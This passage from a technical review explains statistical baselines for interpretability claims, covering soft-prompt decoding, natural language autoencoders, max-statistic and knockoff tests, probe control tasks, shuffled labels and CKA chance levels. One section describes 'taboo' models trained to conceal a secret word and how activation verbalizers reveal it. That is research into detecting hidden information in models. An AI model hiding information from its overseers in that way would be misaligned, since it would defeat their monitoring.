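With γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt training. A larger γ keeps the vectors closer to the chosen text but lowers accuracy somewhat, and 0.01 was a good compromise. The experiments used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 irrelevant texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were passages from a large text collection, including a piece of computer code.

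| Task | Accuracy of free prompts | Accuracy of prompts tied to irrelevant text | Overlap of decoded and chosen text (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Tying a prompt to a correct description of the task reduced accuracy by about 1.5% in relative terms, the same as tying it to an irrelevant text. The loss shrank as the models grew, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were the exception, as the overlap with the chosen text fell below 60% for prompts of four tokens.

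A nearest token identifies only a region of the space. Infinitely many vectors have "sheep" as their nearest token, and the layers above can respond very differently to each. The small remaining errors in decoding were sometimes more informative than the text itself. In one prompt for rating film reviews, for example, "passive sheep" was decoded as "terrible sheep".

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for these prompts and started each one at the embeddings of the chosen text, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces misleading prompts. It does show that no null model for the cosine can validate this kind of reading, because the decoded words did not describe the task even though they were the closest words to the vectors.

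### Readings in whole sentences

Newer methods replace the word list with a written description. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into its input in place of ordinary tokens. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced in 2026, a verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

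The set of candidates is now every possible text. Suppose a reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions and about 152,000 tokens, assigned a random direction to each text of 100 tokens. By the formula for the best of N, some text would match any given target with a cosine of about 0.70. Nobody could search that many texts, and a trained reconstructor does not assign directions at random, but the calculation shows how much a paragraph can encode about a vector without describing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a good reconstruction proves that the text holds enough information to recreate the activation, but not that what the text says about the activation is true.

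Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested NLAs against mismatched descriptions. A second language model answered questions about a passage, once using only the description of that passage's activation and once using only the description from a closely related passage with a different answer. For "Alice lent Bob a book", the mismatched description would come from "Bob lent Alice a book". This null keeps the topic and most of the vocabulary. Early in training, the correct answer was about two to three times as probable with the right description as with the mismatched one. A few hundred updates later, it was about three to eleven times as probable, so the descriptions carry information about the particular passage.

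In the four publicly released NLAs that Lek and colleagues examined, however, a judging model rated 76–93% of the descriptions' individual claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text before the activation. For a sentence that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained three different invented names. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, for instance if they reflect what the model predicts will come next, but a reader cannot tell which. Beating the mismatched baseline is therefore evidence for the description as a whole but little evidence for any single claim in it.

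A stricter test uses "taboo" models, which researchers have trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve of them, made by training four base models on each of the words moon, ship and snow. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions in the text, depending on the model. When the same text was passed through three copies trained on different words, the descriptions gave three different answers, so the verbalizer cannot simply have been reconstructing the input.

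These percentages need their own baseline, which is how often each word appears in descriptions of models hiding something else. The baseline matters even more when researchers read several samples. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of taboo models and verbalized the differences, which revealed the secret word for most of the models. They sampled four descriptions per vector, and one of their two measures counts a success if any of the four contains the word. If the samples were independent, a word that appears in 10% of unrelated descriptions would pass this measure by chance 34% of the time.

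The same paper handles a related problem well in its test of word analogies. The team computed, for example, king − man + woman from activations and counted how often the description of the result included the expected fourth word. The rate was 80–87% when the activations came from the words' own positions. Because a description of "woman" alone might include "queen", Blasi Núñez and colleagues also verbalized the third word by itself and kept only the analogies in which its description never included the answer. The rate for those analogies was still 77–82%.

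### Comparing best with best

The general remedy for search inflation is to repeat the entire search on null targets and compare the best real score with the best null scores. This is the max-statistic method, which the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed for multiple testing in the early 1990s. For a direction and a vocabulary it works as follows:

1. Fix every step of the search, including the list of tokens, any centering and the score.
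2. Draw B null targets, for instance covariance-matched directions or vectors built from shuffled labels.
3. Run the search on each null target and record only its highest score.
4. Compute the p-value with the usual formula, counting the null maxima that are at least as large as the observed maximum.

Every null search uses the real vocabulary, so the baseline includes its near-copies, clusters and shared mean, and there is no need to estimate an effective number of independent tokens. The same threshold applies to tokens below the top match. Any token whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of the null maxima is significant, and the probability of any false positive in the list stays at about 5%.

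The max-statistic method also takes little compute. It can reach a p-value of 0.05 with 19 null targets, although a few hundred give a much steadier threshold. With the Bonferroni correction, each of 50,257 tokens would need a p-value below one in a million, which takes about a million null targets.

Some tokens score highly with almost every target, perhaps because they lie along a high-variance direction. These tokens dominate the null maxima and can hide a real match with a token that usually scores lower. Subtracting each token's average null score and dividing by the standard deviation of its null scores puts all tokens on the same scale before the search takes the maximum.

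The null search must include everything the researcher tried. If the reported match is the best over several layers, prompt sets or versions of the vector, each null target must get the same number of attempts. The same principle applies to interpretation. The researcher can mix the real list with 19 null lists and ask a reader who does not know which list is real to rank them by coherence. If the real list comes first, p is 1/20.

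### Confirming a match on new data

Held-out data are a common alternative, but they help only if a coincidental match could fail to recur in them. Suppose a researcher estimates an honesty vector from half of the prompts and finds that its nearest token is "velvet", with a cosine of 0.15. The other half of the prompts will probably give almost the same vector, so "velvet" will be near it again. This rules out noise from the choice of prompts, but a stable vector could still point towards "velvet" by chance, which is the kind of match that search inflation produces.

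A better test uses a second network trained from a different random seed. The researcher has already chosen the word, so there is no search to correct for, and with 768 isotropic dimensions a cosine of 0.06 is enough for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. The researcher can also test a consequence other than the cosine, such as whether passages about fabric lie further along the direction than similar passages about something else. New collections of text provided such a test for neuron 221, whose apparent link with songs disappeared outside the online questions.

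### False discovery rates and knockoffs

Controlling the chance of even one false positive is unnecessarily strict when the result is a long list of features and a few errors would do little harm. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) discusses which correction to use in experiments that alter a network's components and measure the effect. Picking the best-looking of K components makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. A Bonferroni correction fixes this by making the intervals moderately wider. With the simplest interval in the paper, correcting for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small makes each interval about 53% wider. Asiaee also suggests methods that control the false discovery rate, as one of the two corrections in the salmon study did.

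The best-known of these is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than kq/N, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. It then counts the k smallest p-values as significant. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

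Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. Each feature gets a synthetic double that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the outcome. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to test which features in a 32,768-feature SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, help predict whether a film review is positive.

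1. From the SAE's activations on 4,096 sentences, Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation. This choice did not use the sentiment labels.
2. He estimated the covariance of those features and drew 512 knockoffs from a normal distribution that matches it.
3. He trained one classifier on all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
4. For each feature j he computed Wⱼ, the absolute weight of the feature minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.
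5. He selected every feature with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

The last step works because an uninformative feature is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative ones lie above t. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a Wⱼ of −0.158 or less. If the assumptions hold, at most about 13 of the 129 features that passed should be false discoveries on average.

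The main assumption is that each feature and its knockoff are interchangeable. SAE activations are zero on many inputs and usually cannot be negative, while the knockoffs are drawn from a normal distribution. Matching the covariance does not make them interchangeable, and the paper does not measure how much this affects the error rate. Repeating the analysis with shuffled sentiment labels would help check this assumption, because every feature would then be uninformative and positive and negative values of Wⱼ should balance. The knockoffs are also random, so another draw could lead to a somewhat different set of selected features, and the paper reports only one seed.

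The paper goes too far when it concludes that the other 75% of the features "represent noise or spurious correlations". A feature can miss the threshold because the test lacks power. This is likely when some features are nearly redundant, because the construction then makes every knockoff almost a copy of its original. The method also tests whether a feature adds information given all the others. If two identical features both track praise, neither adds anything to the other, so both would count as uninformative.

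The reported 5.4-fold separation between selected and unselected features isn't independent evidence either, because Enkhbayar selected the features by the same statistic. Even with pure normal noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2. Under the knockoff method, about half of all uninformative features should have a negative Wⱼ, which is a simpler explanation for the negative values than Enkhbayar's suggestion that features outperformed by their knockoffs may encode misleading patterns.

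## Shuffled labels and randomized networks in probing

Enkhbayar's sentiment classifier was a probe, and many of the vectors in similarity claims are probe weights. Before comparing a "sentiment direction" with another vector, a researcher needs evidence that the probe detects something the network has learned, and high accuracy is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

### Training a probe

The researcher runs the network on labelled examples and records the activation h at one layer for each. A linear probe has a weight vector w and an offset b for every class, and it turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

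P(class k given h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Training adjusts only the probe, not the network, to raise the probability of the correct labels on most of the examples. The probe is then evaluated by its accuracy on the remaining examples. With two classes, w₁ − w₂ is the concept direction. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more nonlinear layers between the activation and the class scores, so it can find patterns that a linear probe misses.

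The accuracy of random guessing among K classes, 1/K, is often the wrong baseline. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Random guessing gives 50% on this task, but always choosing the more common answer gives 78.33%, and every probe they trained on a GPT-2 with random weights scored exactly that.

Word identity is a bigger problem. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe can tag it correctly as soon as the activations reveal which word it is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) extends this argument to whole sentences. If a network gives every token in every sentence a different vector, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the vector. The vector then carries exactly as much information about any label as the sentence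 does, whatever the network has learned. There is therefore rarely any doubt that the information is present, but it remains open whether a simple probe can read it and whether training made it easier to read.

### Labels shuffled across examples

The simplest baseline is a permutation test that shuffles the labels across all examples and retrains the probe. The resulting accuracy is largely predictable. If class k makes up a share pₖ of the test labels and a share qₖ of the probe's predictions, and the predictions are unrelated to the labels, the expected accuracy is Σ pₖqₖ. With K equally common classes, this is 1/K regardless of the probe's capacity.

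*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses probes on 13 language models to sort retrieved evidence into three classes. With shuffled labels, the probes' accuracy was 0.332 ± 0.013, consistent with the 1/K expected for K = 3 classes, compared with 0.69–0.91 with the real labels. Although the shuffled score is predictable, running the shuffle can expose an error in the procedure. For example, if a researcher used the test labels to choose features, the shuffled score would also rise above 1/K.

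Shuffling all the labels cannot rule out a confound, because it destroys every link between labels and activations, including the spurious ones. Suppose a model answers short questions correctly more often than long ones. A probe that reads only question length would then predict correctness well with the real labels and fall to chance with shuffled ones, just as a probe for correctness itself would.

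*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a shuffled-label test. Its probes predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. The paper measures them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Shuffling the labels lowered the AUROC from 0.71–0.77 to 0.488 on average, and the paper concludes that the probe is not reading "spurious structure in the hidden states". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that something in the activations predicts correctness.

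The average of 0.488 also covers all layers. At the best layer for each model, the shuffled probes averaged 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the style of the questions, and one reached 0.622. Choosing the best layer is a small search, so the baseline for a real score from the best layer should be these higher values.

### Control tasks

A control task is a probing task with randomly assigned labels that the probe can nevertheless learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built one for part-of-speech tagging by drawing a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word. If "dog" draws "preposition", every occurrence of "dog" counts as a preposition, in the test sentences as well as the training sentences. The draws follow the frequencies of the 45 real tags. Grammar is no help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each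 word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences of annotated newspaper text.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
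| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 points on random ones, so its advantage on real tags is not evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removed much of the probe's capacity to memorize and barely reduced accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly disables parts of the probe during training, left the large MLP's selectivity at 4.1.

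The MLP was even less selective on a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word type always attaches to the same one of three places, which are the word itself, the first word of the sentence and the last word. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both the linguistic task and the control task.

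Control accuracy measures how easily this probe can memorize words from these activations, not how much it memorized on the real task. A probe that memorized the usual tag of every word would do well on both tasks, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Subtracting control accuracy from accuracy on the real task therefore doesn't divide the latter into a memorized part and a linguistic part.

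### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is an artificial one. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it one tag everywhere. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context. The ideal solution needs no learned parameters at all. It looks up each word's tag in the training data and gives unseen words the most common tag, for an accuracy of

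1 − (share of test tokens with unseen words) × (error rate of the most common tag on those tokens)

Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors those that memorize poorly. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalize memorization, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They also reject the distinction between a probe that reads the representation and one that learns the task. In their view, probing estimates how much information the activations carry about the label. Every probe gives a lower bound on that quantity, so they recommend using the most accurate probe one can train.

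Their alternative to a control task changes the representation and keeps the real labels. It replaces each of BERT's vectors with a fixed vector for the word alone, which preserves word identity and removes context. The gain is the reduction in uncertainty that BERT provides beyond the word:

gain = H(tag given word vector) − H(tag given BERT vector)

Here H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. For English, the tag has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Using fastText word vectors reduces this to 0.39 bits, and using BERT reduces it to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits over fastText. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain cannot be negative, because anyone who can recover the word from BERT's vector can also look up its fastText vector. The negative estimates therefore reflect imperfect probes.

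The argument for using the most accurate probe is right if the claim is about the total amount of information. But a similarity claim about a probe's direction is about a linear pattern, and a powerful nonlinear probe can succeed where no such pattern exists. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction is a separate matter, which their framework does not define. For claims about directions, the more useful part of their proposal is the comparison with word vectors, which also works with a linear probe.

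Li and colleagues found a different problem with control tasks. These tasks rest on the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation, and that control accuracy therefore depends only on the probe. To test this, they gave the same control task to probes on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. They used an MLP, a linear probe and prompting, which trains a sequence of vectors to place before the input so that the model itself predicts the label.

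| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Control accuracy was lower on the random network than on the trained one for all three probes, with the largest drop for prompting, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A probe must identify the word to solve the control task, and training evidently makes words easier to identify. Selectivity subtracts control accuracy from task accuracy, so it penalizes the trained network for this improvement.

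The two baselines also disagree about prompting. On the trained network, it has the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. On the random network, prompting barely exceeds the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag, so by that standard it learns the least by itself. (The probes differ in more than complexity, because the linear one reads only the last layer and the MLP reads a learned mixture of all of them.)

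On a random GPT-2, the MLP and the linear probe score only 2 or 3 points higher on real tags than on random ones, so nearly everything they extract from it is memorized word identity.

### Why random networks support probes

A probe can succeed even on a network whose weights are all random, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Suppose the token embeddings are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and the probe's weight vector for a class is the sum of the embeddings of the class's n words. A word in the class then scores 1 plus some noise, and any other word scores only noise. The noise has a standard deviation of about √(n/d), or 0.36 for 100 words in 768 dimensions, so the probe usually recognizes the class's words. Later layers blur the pattern by mixing in other tokens, but each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so much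 of the original embedding survives.

The same arithmetic gives a crude sentiment classifier. A researcher can average the token vectors in a film review and take the dot product of that average with a weight vector, made by subtracting the vectors of unfavourable words from those of favourable ones. The result roughly measures how many more favourable than unfavourable words the review contains. This word counting works even in a random network, which has learned nothing about sentiment.

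Not every random operation produces a null model. One control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random matrix to project the activations down to 64 dimensions. This preserves squared lengths on average and changes the cosine between two perpendicular vectors by about 1/√64, or 0.125. Most of the geometry survives, so a probe's success after the projection does not count against it. The paper therefore treats the projection as a restricted version of the representation. Another of its controls is easier to interpret because it trains the probe on short character sequences from the text, without using the language model.

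### Three tests against randomized networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the p-value formula to probes in three experiments, each using 100 randomized networks as the null model.

In the first experiment, the team probed BERT for sentiment. They averaged the token vectors at each layer for 1,000 sentences from film reviews, then trained a linear probe to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the probe on each tenth of the data after training it on the other nine. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of BERT models with all their weights randomized, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

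The second experiment trained probes to predict parts of speech from individual token vectors in 500 sentences of news text. Probes on trained BERT were most accurate in the middle layers. Only these layers significantly outperformed the randomized models, and by much less than they outperformed the most-common-tag baseline. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech because, as the paper explains, much of that information is available from the token embeddings and is preserved by random layers.

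The third repeated an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had argued that language models represent space and time. The replication used a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from Pythia-160m's activations, averaged over the tokens of the place name. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. This null model kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the transformer blocks, the layers after them.

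The raw embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45, presumably because pieces of names such as "San" or "-grad" are typical of particular regions. After the randomized blocks, R² was still about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did somewhat better. The embeddings scored about 100 standard deviations above the mean of the random-guessing baseline, and the final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the mean of the randomized-block baseline.

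The coordinate result holds, but most of the apparent map inside the model requires no trained layer beyond the embeddings. The remaining advantage is small in R² but large in Z, so the 100 randomized networks must have produced very similar scores. Trained layers could plausibly produce this advantage by combining the tokens of a name, since "San" and "Jose" together locate a place better than the average of their separate embeddings does.

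The sentiment result failed a test that was easier in one respect, because its null model randomized the embeddings too. Word counting may be enough to match BERT on this task. The experiment was also small, with 900 training sentences and 768 coordinates for each probe. A result by Thomas Cover implies that a hyperplane can separate 900 points in 768 dimensions under almost any labelling. Without strong regularization, which penalizes large weights, a probe could therefore fit the training labels perfectly whether or not they meant anything. Its accuracy on new sentences would then suffer even if BERT represented sentiment well. The result shows that this experiment cannot support a claim about what BERT learned, but it does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

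Randomizing every weight tests whether training contributed anything to the probe's accuracy, while randomizing only the blocks tests whether the trained layers contributed anything beyond the trained embeddings. Researchers can also compare against an early checkpoint to test whether a property emerged later in training. Randomized baselines also matter for SAEs, which can find apparently interpretable features even in randomized networks.

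### Shuffling within a position

Recent papers tailor the shuffle to a particular confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the activation at each token of a model's written reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the prompt asked for the answer alone. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. They trained probes on 25 tasks to predict this label and tested them only on unseen questions.

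Position in the text is a confound because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could score well by estimating the position and predicting its usual success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls. The first adapts Hewitt and Liang's method by giving every activation at a position the same random label while keeping the overall success rate unchanged. The second shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's exact success rate but removes the link between labels and individual activations.

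| Labels | AUROC, LLaMA 3.1 8B | AUROC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The restricted shuffle shows that position alone gives LLaMA's probes an AUROC of 0.552, which accounts for about 15% of their advantage over guessing. A free shuffle would have given about 0.5 and would not have shown this effect. The random-label control gives a higher figure because it instead measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels for positions.

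The real probes beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of model and task, but a positive difference is not always meaningful. For Qwen on a causal judgement task, the real AUROC was only 0.524 and varied by 0.053 between folds, so the margin of 0.042 over the control is no evidence of a signal.

The within-position shuffle also does not control for question difficulty, because it mixes labels across questions. A probe that recognized easy questions would beat this null even if it could not tell recovering from failed activations within a single chain of reasoning. Testing whether it can make that distinction requires a second null that shuffles labels within each question.

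### Other restricted shuffles

Labels that form a sequence need a different restriction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks to track a running quantity, such as the current nesting depth in a string of brackets. Guessing among the eleven possible depths gives 9.1% accuracy. But the depth after one bracket is always 1, and successive depths differ by exactly 1 until the cap at ten, so predicting from position alone can reach 24.2%. Jiang exchanged entire label sequences between strings, which preserves both regularities. Shuffling individual labels across positions would have made the baseline too low. The control probes scored 24.2–24.3%, and the real probes reached 100%.

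Jiang removed another confound by matching the data instead of restricting the shuffle. The probe had to identify which of two types the innermost open bracket was. A classifier that knew only how many brackets of each kind had appeared scored 75.5%. Jiang built a test set from strings with the same counts and the same last four tokens but different answers, on which that classifier scored exactly 50%. On this set, a linear probe on the third of four layers scored 96.1% for a transformer trained to predict the bracket type and 54.3% for one trained to predict depth. Matching removes the confound from both the real score and the baseline, but it discards every example without a counterpart.

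Frequency and form are common potential confounds when probing for properties of words. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize 35 broad WordNet categories, such as animals, from the unembeddings of Pythia models. Words in one category may share a typical frequency or length, and unembeddings reflect both. The team therefore sorted tokens into bins by frequency, token length, vector length, spacing and token class, and shuffled the category labels only within bins. As further checks, they trained probes on those five properties alone and on random sets of tokens matched to the real categories.

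### Choosing what to shuffle and what to hold fixed

For probes, Farine's rule for null models means shuffling labels only among examples that match on every variable that could predict the label without supporting the claim. A free shuffle tests whether the label is independent of the activation, while a shuffle within groups tests whether they are independent given the grouping variable, such as position or frequency. Comparing two networks involves no labels, so a researcher can instead shuffle which inputs are paired across the networks.

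| Possible explanation for the score | Suitable baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Class frequencies or an error in the procedure | Labels shuffled across all examples |
| The probe's capacity to memorize words | A fixed random label for each word type |
| Word identity without context | Real labels shuffled among occurrences of the same word, or a probe on fixed word vectors |
| Position in the text | Labels shuffled within positions, or whole label sequences exchanged |
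| Token frequency or length | Labels shuffled within bins |
| Architecture and input text | All weights randomized |
| Trained embeddings | Only the later layers randomized |

The shuffle must also move whole independent units. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests probes on models of EEG, the brain's electrical activity. In one dataset the label varies within each patient's recordings, so the paper shuffles labels within patients, which gives null scores of 0.502 ± 0.010 against an observed 0.793. In another, the label is whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. All of a person's recordings share that label, so the paper averages them and shuffles the labels across people, which gives null scores of 0.507 ± 0.114 against an observed 0.860.

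The second observed score is higher but only about 3 standard deviations above its null, compared with 29 for the first. Both have p = 0.0099, the smallest value that 100 shuffles allow. If the paper had shuffled the Alzheimer's labels across individual recordings, it would have treated many recordings of one person as independent evidence, and the null scores would probably have varied far too little.

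Holding more properties fixed makes the test stricter but leaves fewer ways to shuffle. A group with n examples, k of them positive, has C(n, k) possible arrangements of its labels, and the total number of arrangements is the product over all groups. A group whose labels are all the same has only one arrangement. Shuffling parts of speech within word types, for instance, leaves the labels for "the" unchanged and tests the probe only on ambiguous words such as "love". With four groups that each hold one positive and one negative example, there are only 16 arrangements, so p cannot fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. Twenty such groups allow about a million arrangements.

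A researcher can also hold too much fixed when shuffling labels. Difficult questions tend to need longer answers, so in a test of whether a network represents question difficulty, shuffling only among questions with equally long answers may remove part of the real effect. Before choosing the groups, the researcher has to decide whether answer length is a confound or part of what "difficult" means, because this can't be determined from the data.

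## Comparing whole representation spaces

To test whether a vision model arranges a set of pictures in the same pattern as a language model arranges their captions, researchers compare how the inputs relate to one another within each network. The two networks' vectors usually have different numbers of coordinates. Even when the numbers match, the fifth coordinate in one network has no connection with the fifth coordinate in the other, so a cosine between their vectors would be meaningless.

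### Linear CKA and neighbour overlap

Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations for the same n inputs, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. The entries of XᵀY measure how each coordinate of one network varies with each coordinate of the other. There is an equivalent recipe: for each network, list the dot products between all pairs of inputs, including each input with itself, and take the cosine between the two lists. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either space leaves it unchanged, so a high score does not mean that the networks use the same directions.

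Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the sizes of the dot products and asks only which inputs are close together:

overlap(X, Y) = average over all inputs i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) is the corresponding set in the second.

The two scores can disagree badly. Suppose two networks with one coordinate each represent six words:

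| Network | dog | wolf | car | truck | rose | tulip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | −6 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | −6 | −4 | 4 | 6 |

The second network has the animals and the vehicles the other way round. XᵀY is 56, and XᵀX and YᵀY are both 106, so CKA is 56²/106², or 0.28. With k = 1 the overlap is 1, because every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. Each score averages 0.2 over all possible pairings of the two rows, so the CKA is close to chance and the overlap is far above it. But six words are too few for a significant result, since one random pairing in 15 also gives a perfect overlap.

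### Scores from unrelated data

With many coordinates, unrelated representations can have a very high CKA. Suppose X and Y hold independent standard normal values and both have width d. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of products with random signs, and its square averages n − 1, so the numerator averages d²(n − 1). In XᵀX, the squares of the d diagonal entries average (n − 1)(n + 1), and those of the d(d − 1) other entries average n − 1. Together they come to d(n − 1)(n + d), and the same holds for YᵀY. Hence

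chance CKA ≈ d²(n − 1) / (d(n − 1)(n + d)) = d/(n + d)

The chance similarity is 0.5 when the number of coordinates d equals the number of inputs n, and 0.89 when d = 8n. Comparing each input with itself inflates the score. When coordinates far outnumber inputs, different inputs are nearly perpendicular in both networks, so both lists of dot products have large values for the self-comparisons and small values elsewhere. This gives the two lists a high cosine whatever the inputs are.

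Real activations are not isotropic, and their chance level is usually much lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all pairings of the inputs:

chance CKA = √(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio of the centered activations in the sample, which measures their effective number of dimensions. For isotropic data it is about d(n − 1)/(n + d), which recovers the formula above. Width affects the chance level only through the participation ratio. If both networks have a participation ratio of 50, the chance level for 1,024 inputs is about 0.05, whether they have 768 coordinates or 8,192.

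The inflation also affects representations that are related. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that if two isotropic representations share part of their signal, then for a fixed number of inputs their measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the shared part is.

The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on network width. If two networks are unrelated, an input's k nearest neighbours in one are no more likely than any of the other n − 1 inputs to be its neighbours in the second. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

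### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These chance levels became important because Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. Since pictures and text are views of the same world, under this hypothesis models trained on either should represent it more similarly as they improve.

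For evidence, they first surveyed earlier reports that networks were becoming more similar. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using neighbour overlap with k = 10 at the best-matching pair of layers. More capable language models overlapped more with the vision models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original study found only a "weak trend" with CKA. When they reran the comparison for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, they measured an overlap of 0.135. That is more than ten times the chance level, but the two models share only one or two of every ten neighbours.

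### Calibration by shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues identify two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. First, the CKA expected by chance tends to be higher for wider models. Second, deeper models have more layer pairs to search for the best match. Networks of 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, while networks of 24 and 80 layers have 1,920. This search inflates the best score more for deeper models, although the similarity of neighbouring layers reduces the effect.

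Their correction works for any similarity score s. It shuffles the rows of Y, so that each picture gets another picture's caption, and recomputes the score, typically 200 to 500 times. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of the null scores and the observed score together. With 500 shuffles it is the 476th of the 501 scores in ascending order. For a score whose maximum is 1,

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

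A perfect similarity score stays at 1, and an unrelated pair of representations scores exactly 0 at least 95% of the time. The p-value comes from the usual formula.

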